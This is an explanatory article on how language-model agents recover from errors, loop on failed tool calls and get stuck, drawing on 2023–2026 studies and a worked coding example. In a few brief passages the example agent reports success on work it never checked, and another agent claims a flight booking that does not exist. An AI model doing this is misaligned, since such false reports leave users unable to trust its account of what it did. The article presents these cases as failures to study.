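# Error recovery, looping and getting stuck in language-model agents

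## What an agent must do to recover from an error

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. People use agents to write and repair code, browse websites, edit documents and handle customer requests. Error recovery begins when something goes wrong, such as a command failing, a page not loading or an edit landing in the wrong place. An agent recovers when it returns to a course that can still finish the task. Agents often fail to recover, even from small mistakes that are easy to fix. They repeatedly send the same failed command, or hand in work they never checked.

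### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and cannot carry out actions, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. The software around it, called the harness, provides the memory and carries out the actions. Some writers call all or part of this software the scaffold.

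*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model then either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

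An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as the contents of a file, the output of a test or an error message. The trajectory is the full record of actions, observations and the model's own text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can end its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

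The record grows with every step, but a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, including both input and output. This limit is called the context window. When a run gets close to it, the harness has to shorten the record, which is called context compression. Codex replaces the history with a smaller list of items. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. This is a serious problem for recovery because the model has no other memory of the run. If the summary leaves out a failed attempt, the model chooses its next action as though the attempt had never happened.

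### One failed edit

Suppose a shop gives ten percent off orders of 100 dollars or more, and free shipping on orders above 100 dollars. The test for the discount on an order of exactly 100 dollars fails, and a user asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent runs the tests, sees the one failure and opens the file `cart.py`:

```
def shipping_fee(amount):
	if amount > 100:
		return 0
	return 8

def order_total(amount):
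	if amount > 100:
		return amount * 0.9
	return amount
```

The bug is in `order_total`, which uses `>` where it needs `>=`. The agent calls an editing tool of the kind that Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents. The call contains the old text and its replacement. The old text must match the file exactly, including indentation, and in only one place. Since `if amount > 100:` occurs twice, the agent includes the line below it. But the file uses tabs for indentation and the agent has written spaces, so the harness returns an error: "No match found for replacement. Please check your text and try again."

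To recover from an error, an agent must detect it, find its cause, choose a different action, undo any damage, and decide whether to continue, ask the user or stop. Some of these steps may need no work.

The agent has to do almost nothing to detect the error in this case, because the harness flags the result as an error. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this an explicit failure and distinguishes it from implicit failures, where a tool returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. An agent can also cause an unnoticed error itself. Say it gives up on the editing tool and runs a one-line shell command that replaces `amount > 100` with `amount >= 100` throughout the file. The command finishes normally and the failing test now passes, but the command has also changed `shipping_fee`, so the shop now ships 100-dollar orders for free. A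 syntax check would not catch this, because the file is still valid Python. The agent would have to compare the file before and after the command, or run a test that covers shipping.

The "no match" message gives no reason for the mismatch. The agent may have copied the line wrongly, opened another copy of the file, or already changed the line. The whitespace may also differ, which the agent could check with a command that prints invisible characters. A wrong diagnosis undermines the steps that follow. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the term "recovery mismatch" for a repair that does not address the underlying cause. For example, if the whitespace is wrong but the agent blames an outdated copy of the file, it may reload the file and send the same spaces again. Harness developers can make the diagnosis easier. *SWE-agent*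 (2024), an early harness for coding agents, automatically reverses an edit that breaks a file's syntax, then shows the agent the error, how the edited code would have looked, and the original code in one message.

Once the agent knows why the edit failed, the obvious next step is to resend it with tabs. If it doesn't know, it may take the error message's "try again" literally and repeat the same call, which fails in the same way. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with identical arguments and gets back the same observation. Running the tests again after a successful edit does not count, because the same command returns a new result. An agent can also be stuck without meeting this definition. If it tries four spaces, then six, then eight, but never a tab, every edit fails even though every call is new.

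The failed edit left the file unchanged, so the agent has nothing to undo. After the shell command, it has to restore the shipping rule. How hard that is depends partly on the harness. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, though Anthropic notes that snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases. The April 2025 version of Anthropic's editing tool removed the undo command, and the documentation now advises developers to make their own backups. Careless undoing can also do damage. If the agent restores `cart.py` to the last version the user committed, it recovers the shipping rule but erases any later work the user had not committed, and every later step then builds on a damaged workspace.

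Finally, the agent must decide how to continue. After a good edit, it should run the tests and finish. If the shop's written policy gives the discount only *above* 100 dollars, the test itself may be wrong, and the agent should ask. If it has no permission to write to the file, it should stop and report that.

Premature abandonment is ending the task, or submitting an unchecked answer, while useful steps remain. For example, the agent gets one "no match" and tells the user that it cannot edit the file, or it sends the edit with tabs and reports success without running the test. In a derailment, the agent keeps acting but no longer pursues the assigned task. After finding the tabs, for example, it starts converting the whole project to spaces, installs a formatting program, changes the program's settings and never gets back to the discount. An agent can also carry on after the work is done.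 *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures into types and labels this one "termination miss", grouping it with premature termination and the step loop as control-flow failures.

All these names describe what an observer sees in the trajectory, but failures at different steps of recovery can produce the same symptom. An agent that repeats the edit may have missed the error, blamed the wrong cause, or identified the right cause and sent the old call anyway. The difference matters because a more informative error message could help an agent that misdiagnosed the problem but would do little for one that had already diagnosed it correctly.

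These steps don't always appear in the record, either. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) marks the onset of an error, the agent's recognition of it, and the recovery. In one of the paper's web runs, the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, types "SEA" there at step 4, recognizes the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8. The paper also describes an agent that switches back and forth between two product pages, learns nothing new, and then picks the product that meets the requirements. That agent recovered, but the record doesn't show when, or whether, it noticed that it was repeating itself.

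Duan and colleagues also distinguish errors from failures. An error is an incorrect state that may lead to a failure, which is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver. Recovery in their sense therefore applies only to the error, so the agent in `cart.py` can handle the tabs correctly and still leave the user without a working discount.

### When repeating the call is right

It would be a mistake to train or program an agent never to repeat itself. Some errors are temporary, and the right response is to send the same call again. Others will recur until something changes, whether in the call or in the world outside it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors into four kinds according to the action they call for. Applied to the `cart.py` task, their scheme looks like this:

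| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A server is briefly unavailable while the agent installs the test library | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The old text has spaces where the file has tabs | Call again with corrected text |
| Unrecoverable | The agent has no permission to write to the file | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The test command ends with an error code and no explanation | Depends on the context: another command, another path or a report |

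Zhu and colleagues add a case missing from this table, in which one tool has failed permanently but another can do the same job. The agent should then switch tools, and stop only if no substitute exists.

An error message does not always show what kind of error occurred. Programmers of ordinary cloud software have the same difficulty, and Microsoft's *Retry pattern* describes their usual solution. The program retries at once after a rare glitch, but waits first if the service is busy. It lengthens the wait with each attempt, and after a set number of attempts it gives up and reports the fault. Each failed attempt is evidence that another will fail, so a server that has been unavailable five times over ten minutes is no longer worth trying a sixth time. The strict definition of a looping action is therefore a little too broad as well as too narrow, because it includes a sensible second attempt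 at a server that is still down, which repeats a call and gets the same observation.

Retrying can also do harm. Suppose the agent has fixed the discount and asks the code-hosting service to open a review request, and the call times out. The service may never have received the call, or it may have opened the request and failed to send the reply, in which case a second call opens a duplicate. A duplicate payment would be worse than a duplicate review request. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that retrying risks duplicate effects, while not retrying can leave the task incomplete. It treats a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first call did not execute, or if the service guarantees that a repeat is harmless. Services can offer that guarantee through an idempotency key, a label attached to a call that lets the service recognize a repeat and avoid doing the work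 twice. An agent with neither the proof nor the guarantee should first check whether the review request exists, if the service allows it.

### How training changes the next action

Developers can try to improve recovery by changing the harness or by training the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each continuation of a text is, and therefore how likely the agent is to take each possible next action.

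Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories, often runs that solved their tasks or runs by a stronger model. Developers adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what the record contains at each point. For `cart.py`, a useful record would show the "no match" error, the check for invisible characters and the edit with tabs. A record in which the first edit succeeded doesn't show what to do when it fails. But if a record includes a failed edit, the model learns the mistake along with the repair unless developers exclude that edit from the text to imitate.

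Preference training uses pairs of possible next actions for the same history, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Chen and colleagues extract these pairs from an agent's own runs. The rejected action is the looping call, the chosen action is the first later action that breaks the loop, and the history is everything before the looping call. In the `cart.py` example, the rejected action would be the second attempt with spaces, and the chosen action might be the command that prints invisible characters. They train with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the chosen action relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. The method does not require knowing whether the run eventually solved the task.

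Reinforcement learning from task outcomes doesn't require examples for the model to copy. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each finished run, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, with some form of reinforcement learning. The score, or reward, can be as simple as whether the tests pass. Hugging Face calls a reward sparse if it arrives once, at the end of the run, and dense if it arrives at every step. With a sparse reward that depends only on the tests, a run in which the agent sent the bad edit six times before finding the tabs scores the same as one in which it found them at once. The run with the shell command that broke the shipping rule also gets the full reward, unless a test covers shipping.

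## How agents fall into repeated actions

Since success rates hide repeated actions, researchers who want to study them have to count the repeats themselves.

AgentBench, one of the first broad tests of agents, found in 2023 that agents exceeded their task limits mainly because they repeated earlier content. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, lists step repetition as one of its failure types. Chen and colleagues, who cite both, measured how often agents repeat a call and what makes them repeat calls more often.

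### Counting repeats

Their definition requires no judgment about whether an action was sensible. At step t the agent makes a tool call aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. A function κ puts the call into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the arguments make no difference. The pair xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ) is the signature of the step, and a program compares it with every earlier signature in the run:

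sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t, and sₜ = 0 otherwise.

A step with sₜ = 1 is a looping action. The two observations must match byte for byte, but the two calls can be many steps apart. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, however much useful work it also contains, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples comes from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. The agent runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an online server that the agent has not yet visited, and another marks a server as visited. This is the relevant part of the run:

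| Tool call | Result | Looping action? |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | 3,0 | No |
| (Several turns of other work) | | |
| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | 3,0 | Yes |
| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | 3,0 | Yes |
| (Later) Mark row 3, column 0 as visited | | No |

The search returns the same server until the agent marks it, so the agent had everything it needed after the first call. The agent eventually marked the server, so the loop only stalled a run that was otherwise making progress.

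A rule that counts only exact repeats misses an agent that tries four spaces, then six, then eight. Chen and colleagues also tested looser rules, including one that counts near-duplicates. Two calls to the same tool are near-duplicates if their arguments differ only slightly, or if different arguments return the same observation. Near-duplicates appeared in about three quarters of Qwen3-8B's runs with the full history, and those runs failed less often than the runs without them. Much of what looks like repetition is ordinary searching, such as checking a grid cell by cell. The exact rule misses some stuck agents, but it rarely counts this kind of searching as a loop.

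### When the harness shortens the record

Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs on 300 CodeGym tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness compressed that history. Compression happened whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). The harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarized everything in between.

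The rate rose from 51.0% to 64.7% when the harness intervened earlier, at 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. Looping actions also increased, from 6.6% of all actions with the full history to 24.8% with summarization at 4,096 tokens.

Most of the other models in the study moved in the same direction:

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, with summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
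| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows cover only the tasks on which the harness compressed something. On those tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rises by a factor of 1.9 with compression, though this figure rests on a single run per setting. Comparing its compressed runs with all of its uncompressed ones gives a factor of 2.9, but that comparison is less fair because compression starts only in long runs, which loop more often anyway.

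Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Its loop rate did not change, and its success rate barely changed, from 17.5% with the full history to 17.8% without it. This model may have used its history too little for the difference to affect its results.

The thresholds in these experiments are very low. The Gemini models got summaries after 1,400 tokens, or roughly a thousand words, because they finished their tasks too quickly for a higher threshold to matter. Working coding agents keep far more text before they compress it. The results are good evidence that losing the record makes loops more common, but we can't infer from them how often a commercial agent loops after a compression in the middle of a long job.

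Chen and colleagues tried several ways to improve the summary, but all of them gave loop rates well above the 29.0% that the same model had with its full history. The standard instruction already asked the model to preserve exact values, results and the actions it had executed. Adding a trace of every executed call gave a loop rate of 52.0%, and adding a ledger of actions already tried gave 62.7%. Two purpose-built compressors, ACON and LLMLingua-2, gave 46.3% and 46.7%.

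### Taking one call out of the record

Summarization changes many things at once, including the text's length and style. To isolate the effect of the record, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks, stopping each history just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the most recent completed tool call and its observation and one without them, and sampled the model's next action eight times from each version.

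The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the pair present and in 48.8% with it removed, about 15 times as often. The two versions of each history differed only in the missing pair, so its removal caused the increase.

The wording of the record hardly mattered in a related test at 150 points where the agent had looped. The model repeated the looping action in 15.3% of samples when it could read the original call and result, in 16.5% when the summary contained a one-line statement of them instead, and in 43.3% when the record was deleted. The failure of the ledgers is therefore a little puzzling, because a ledger is a list of such statements. Perhaps Qwen3-8B leaves calls out when it has to write the ledger itself, or one line among many has less effect than one line alone.

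The full-history agent has a complete record and still loops in 29.0% of runs, so missing memory can't be the only cause of loops. Part of the explanation is that a small chance of repetition at each step adds up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of twelve steps, and the steps were independent, about a third of its runs would contain a repeat. The risk also grows as the run goes on. For the full-history agent, looping actions made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 15 to 19.

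Chen and colleagues also checked whether each repeated call in the compressed runs was still in the model's context. In 25.2% of runs, the agent repeated a call that was still there word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarized, which brings the total to the 57.3%. So compression adds many loops to those that already occur without it. The 25.2% is close to the full-history agent's 29.0%, even though the compressed agent had much less text in its context.

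Another of their probes shows that the record of an action deters repetition less over time. Qwen3-8B chose an action again in 4.9% of samples immediately after first executing it. At the later point where the model had actually looped, it chose the action in 16.5% of samples, even though the record was still present.

The model does use the record to some extent when choosing whether to repeat an action, but not reliably enough to avoid looping. Chen and colleagues picked out 80 points at which an earlier call to the same action had returned something different, so trying again made sense. With the record present, the model repeated the action in 51.7% of samples at these points, about three times as often as at the looping points.

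### A game in which the record never shrinks

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models have 30 steps to get from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. At each step, the model sees the names of the current and target pages, up to 50 links, and a list of every page it has visited. Because this list is never compressed, forgetting cannot explain a loop.

A loop here means visiting any page more than once. This definition is looser than Chen and colleagues' because it counts sensible moves, such as returning to a broad page like "France" to try a different link. Ziomek and colleagues also measure a recovery rate, the share of looping games that the model still wins. A game in which the model breaks out of its loop but then runs out of steps does not count as a recovery.

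They sorted the games by the length of the shortest possible route: three or four clicks for easy games, five or six for medium and seven or eight for hard. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and won 62% of those. On the hard games it looped in 86% and won 10% of those, while it won every hard game in which it did not loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and won 12% of them. (One passage of the paper puts that last figure at 1%, but then Claude could not have won 18% of hard games overall, as it did.)

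The same model can recover well from loops on one task and poorly on another. Models that loop on easy games usually still win, but on hard games they almost never do. How often a model loops is also partly independent of how well it recovers. On medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 won 29% of the games in which it looped, while Llama won only 17%.

The number of times a model visits the same page roughly indicates how stuck it was. On hard games, which allowed at most 30 steps, GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page an average of 7.1 times per game, and Kimi K2 visited its own an average of 6.2 times.

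Each step of a loop can look reasonable on its own. In one game, Gemini 3 was trying to reach the page for the Ionides, a family of art collectors with ties to Greece and Britain. At step 9, on the Parthenon page, it chose Athens, reasoning that the Athens page would probably link to the British Museum. At step 15, it was on the Parthenon page again and chose Athens for almost the same reason. When it returned there at step 26, it observed that Athens had led it in circles, chose Ephesus instead and won.

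In another game, Gemini 3 was looking for Rojhuwas, a village in the Bawal subdistrict of Rewari district in northern India. From step 8 until the game ended at step 30, the model mostly went back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari. When it couldn't reach the village from one page, the other was the natural place to look next.

Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, half of them wins and half losses. In nearly all the loops, the model's reasoning included a statement that it had been on the page before.

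### Newer systems

The Gemini and Claude models in these studies are no longer the strongest available. Counts of loops in later models are harder to find, but two papers from November 2026 include some.

In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) ran two models in SWE-agent on 30 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. They counted a duplicate whenever the agent sent exactly the same call twice in a row. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this three times across its 30 runs, and each time its next call was different. Qwen3-Coder-Plus, an older model specialized for code, never did it.

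These counts are far lower than those in CodeGym, but they measure a narrower kind of repetition. The first repeated search in the server example would not count, because the agent did other work in between. Yang and colleagues also used a detector that compares stretches of a run by features such as the tool, its arguments and the length of the output. It flagged 36 stretches in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs and 19 in Qwen3-Coder-Plus's, and more than 80% of the flags were followed by another in the same run. If the flags are right, these agents rarely repeat a call exactly but quite often repeat similar sequences of actions with small variations, for example by writing one temporary test script after another.

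The flags are not always right. Yang and colleagues examined one run by hand and judged six of its eight flags justified. Chen and colleagues found that near-duplicates accompany success, which is a reason to be careful with any detector based on similarity. A programmer who repeatedly edits and tests also produces similar stretches of work.

In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a 2026 model that chooses from a list of allowed actions in a single pass and writes no reasoning, which makes it fast and cheap to run. They counted Jev as repeating itself when it executed the same action at least three times in the same observed state. On MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching things, Jev repeated itself in 64 of 100 tasks. It solved three of those 64 and all 36 of the others. In ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, Jev failed 30 of 134 tasks,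 and in every failed run it entered a loop and then used up the limit of 100 actions.

Frontier models had no such trouble with the same games. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, completed every ALFWorld and MapReader task and averaged only 9.5 actions in ALFWorld, which leaves very little room for long loops. But these games are easy for a model that strong, and the results from the Wikipedia games suggest that easy tasks are a poor guide to how a model handles loops.

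### Whether loops cause failure

In every one of these studies that compares the two, runs with loops end badly more often than runs without them. Chen and colleagues give the failure rates for six models, all with summarization:

| Model | Failure rate, looping runs | Failure rate, loop-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
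| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

The same pattern appears in averages as well as in single runs. In LLM-WikiRace, models with a loop frequency ten percentage points higher had a success rate about ten points lower. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested an agent on a puzzle with movable joints and defined a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in an attempt. It found a correlation of −0.69 between loop frequency and success.

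Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, which would explain the correlations in the table, so Gemini 3.1 Pro would not necessarily fail 36 points less often if it stopped repeating itself. An agent that has run out of good ideas tends to repeat an old one, and it would probably have failed anyway. The Wikipedia games support this explanation, since Gemini 3's loop frequency rose from 13% to 86% when only the distance to the target changed.

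Longer runs also give an agent more chances to repeat an action. A successful run stops early, while one that is going badly continues until it reaches the limit. Gemini 3 took about 12 steps on average to win a hard Wikipedia game, and 30 steps in every game it lost. Qwen3-8B looped in 33.2% of its compressed runs of 6 to 10 steps and in 69.1% of those of 11 to 20 steps.

Chen and colleagues also found that, with the full history, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high for Qwen3-8B runs that contained a looping action as for runs that did not. For repeated calls that returned a new result, and so gave the agent information, the ratio was 2. If harmless repeats predict failure at least as well as useless ones, much of the link between repetition and failure must come from the kind of task in which agents repeat themselves.

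Loops still use up tokens and a limited number of turns. Qwen3-8B's looping runs under summarization contained an average of 6.5 looping actions, each of which took one turn. Preventing the repeats would test whether those turns could have made a difference.

Chen and colleagues tested a blocker in the harness that refuses to execute a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs that executed a looping action fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate barely changed (25.3% against 25.1%). The agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, so it wasted nearly as many turns as before. Their preference training stopped most of Qwen3-8B's repetition but hardly changed its success rate either, though two larger Qwen models improved by about seven points.

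Whenever the model Jev repeated a choice, Yu and colleagues replaced it with the model's next-best option. Jev's success rate rose from 39% to 62% on MapReader and from 78% to 89% on ALFWorld. The tasks were the same, so loops must have caused some of the original failures. But Jev still failed 38 of the 100 MapReader tasks when it could hardly repeat itself, because its next-best option was often no better than the action it had been repeating.

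## Why a model chooses an action that has already failed

Forgetting explains many repeated actions, but agents also repeat calls that are still in their context. To explain those repeats, we have to look at how a model chooses its actions.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws a token at random, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, while a temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

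### Loops in written reasoning

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied loops in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. The models worked without tools on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and produced 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or word fragments) at least 20 times. The threshold has to be this strict because mathematical reasoning often repeats expressions for good reasons.

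At temperature 0, smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family:

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models learned to imitate reasoning written by QwQ-32B. A model that imitated QwQ-32B perfectly would loop in about 4% of its responses. The smaller OpenThinker3 model loops in 30%, so most of its loops can't come from imitating QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues attribute them to errors in learning, which are differences between the probabilities in the training data and those the model learned.

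Hard problems also cause more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, because they often found the answer to an easy problem and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

In one problem, the model has to pair up twelve letters, write each pair as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, sort the words, and find the probability that the last one contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there, 50 times each at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful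 insight, compared with one of the student's. Progress was therefore still possible from the point where the student got stuck.

### How an easy step beats a better one

Suppose at some point in a problem, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. Greedy decoding with the teacher's probabilities would always make progress. But the correct step depends on the details of the problem, and the student may be unable to tell which of several steps is correct, while restating a fact is easy in every case.

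Proposition 3.1 of the paper describes the extreme version, in which the student cannot distinguish the cases at all. There are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. The teacher takes the correct action with probability 1 − p and the easy action with probability p. Training minimizes the student's average loss, which is

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ),

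where q₀ is the probability the student gives to the easy action and q₁ to qₙ are those it gives to the others. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, the ratios p/q₀ and ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ are all equal, which gives

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

A student that can't tell the situations apart does best by matching how often each action occurs in the training data as a whole. With p = 0.3 and five situations, the easy action has a probability of 0.30 and each useful action has 0.70/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy action, even though the useful actions have a combined probability of 0.70. With two situations, each useful action has a probability of 0.35, so greedy decoding takes one of them, though not necessarily the correct one. With three or more, it takes the easy action.

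Taking an easy action wastes one step. If the action leads back to the same decision, the student assigns the same probabilities, makes the same choice and gets stuck in a loop.

Pipis and colleagues tested this with a small map on which a start point connects to a junction, and five paths lead from the junction to separate endpoints, one of which is the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and returns to the start with probability 0.3. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these walks. The network learned everything except which path to take at the junction, and with greedy decoding it mostly walked back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter, which made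 the right one easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

(The original version of these map experiments contained a bug. Pipis and colleagues retrained the networks, which changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions, and the AIME tests were unaffected.)

### Returning to the same mistake

A model can also loop when no option is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the walker picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and starts again if it has not reached the goal. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, but it gave some paths slightly higher probabilities than others, and it usually favored the same ones when it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so these small differences decided every choice. The network took its most-visited path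 an average of 11.8 times per test and reached the goal in 44% of tests.

The network had the same first choice on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Its second choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second choice. Most of the persistence therefore seems to come from what the network learned in training, rather than from a path becoming more attractive once taken.

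OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, noticed the resulting contradiction and started over. Gemini 3's repeated choice of Athens in the Wikipedia game follows the same pattern. Both models made progress between repeats, but they made the same decision whenever they returned to the same place.

Changing the training examples removed these loops in the map task. When the walker in the training data slightly favored paths it had not yet tried, the network never took the same path twice under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time.

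### How repetition builds confidence

Once a loop starts, it becomes harder to leave. In two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping responses, the probability of the most likely next token rose toward 1 as the text repeated.

This effect takes very little training data. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand of the map examples with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. The network behaved almost normally at first, but the longer it had been looping, the more likely it was to return to the start. Ordinary training text contains some passages that repeat the same words many times, and these may have the same effect on a language model.

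Even a good model can get stuck in a loop it did not start. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the opening of the student's solution to the divisibility problem, up to the first contradiction, it fixed the mistake every time. When they gave it a later part, after the student had looped several times, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck too. This single example suggests that a history full of repetition can cause more repetition.

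Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that reasoning loops begin at an impasse, and that models repeat the same meaning before they repeat the same text. A detector that looks for identical wording would therefore detect the loop late.

### What temperature can and cannot repair

Providers of reasoning models often recommend a fairly high temperature to prevent loops. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the junction with one easy action at 0.30 and five useful ones at 0.14, this gives:

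| Temperature | Easy action | Each useful action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

A higher temperature gets the student network past the junction more often. But at any temperature, the correct path is no more likely than any of the four wrong ones, because the network never learned to tell them apart. In the first map task, its accuracy at higher temperatures rose only to about 20%, the same as guessing.

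Pipis and colleagues then added some exploration to the training walks, so the walker sometimes took a wrong path and had to come back. Accuracy at temperature 1 rose to 72%, but the network needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. Raising the temperature worked much better in the version with five equally good paths. The network succeeded about 99% of the time at higher temperatures, and its walks at temperature 1 were as short as the teacher's. Randomness works well as a remedy only when the learned probabilities are nearly right.

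The AIME results fit this account. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped, but they still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

### From repeated text to repeated tool calls

The same reasoning should in principle apply to tool calls, which are also sequences of tokens. When the coding agent's edit to `cart.py` fails with "no match" and the agent can't tell which possible cause to check, it may spread its probability over several checks, while resending the edit remains a single easy option. Its training data will also contain many sensible retries. But the comparison is only approximate, because Pipis and colleagues did not test tool calls, and greedy decoding chooses one token at a time rather than a whole action.

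Tool use also adds a record of the failed call, which gives the model something to copy. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely a model was to make a particular wrong call before and after the harness recorded that call and its error message. With four candidate actions to choose from, the average probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the rise remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment, and by this measure the wording of the call accounts for 83% of the effect.

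This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B repeats a call far more often when the record of it is missing. The results probably differ because of where the calls came from. Chen and colleagues removed a call that the model had just chosen, so the model was likely to choose it again from the same starting point. Gumaan inserted mistakes that the models were unlikely to make on their own. When Gumaan let the agents run freely, deleting failed attempts multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding.

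A record of a failed call therefore gives the model information that can discourage a repeat, but also text to copy, which can encourage one. Gumaan's six models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect was weaker in the larger ones. Exact wording also seemed to matter little for Qwen3-8B in Chen and colleagues' tests, so frontier models may not react to a failed call as Gumaan's models do.

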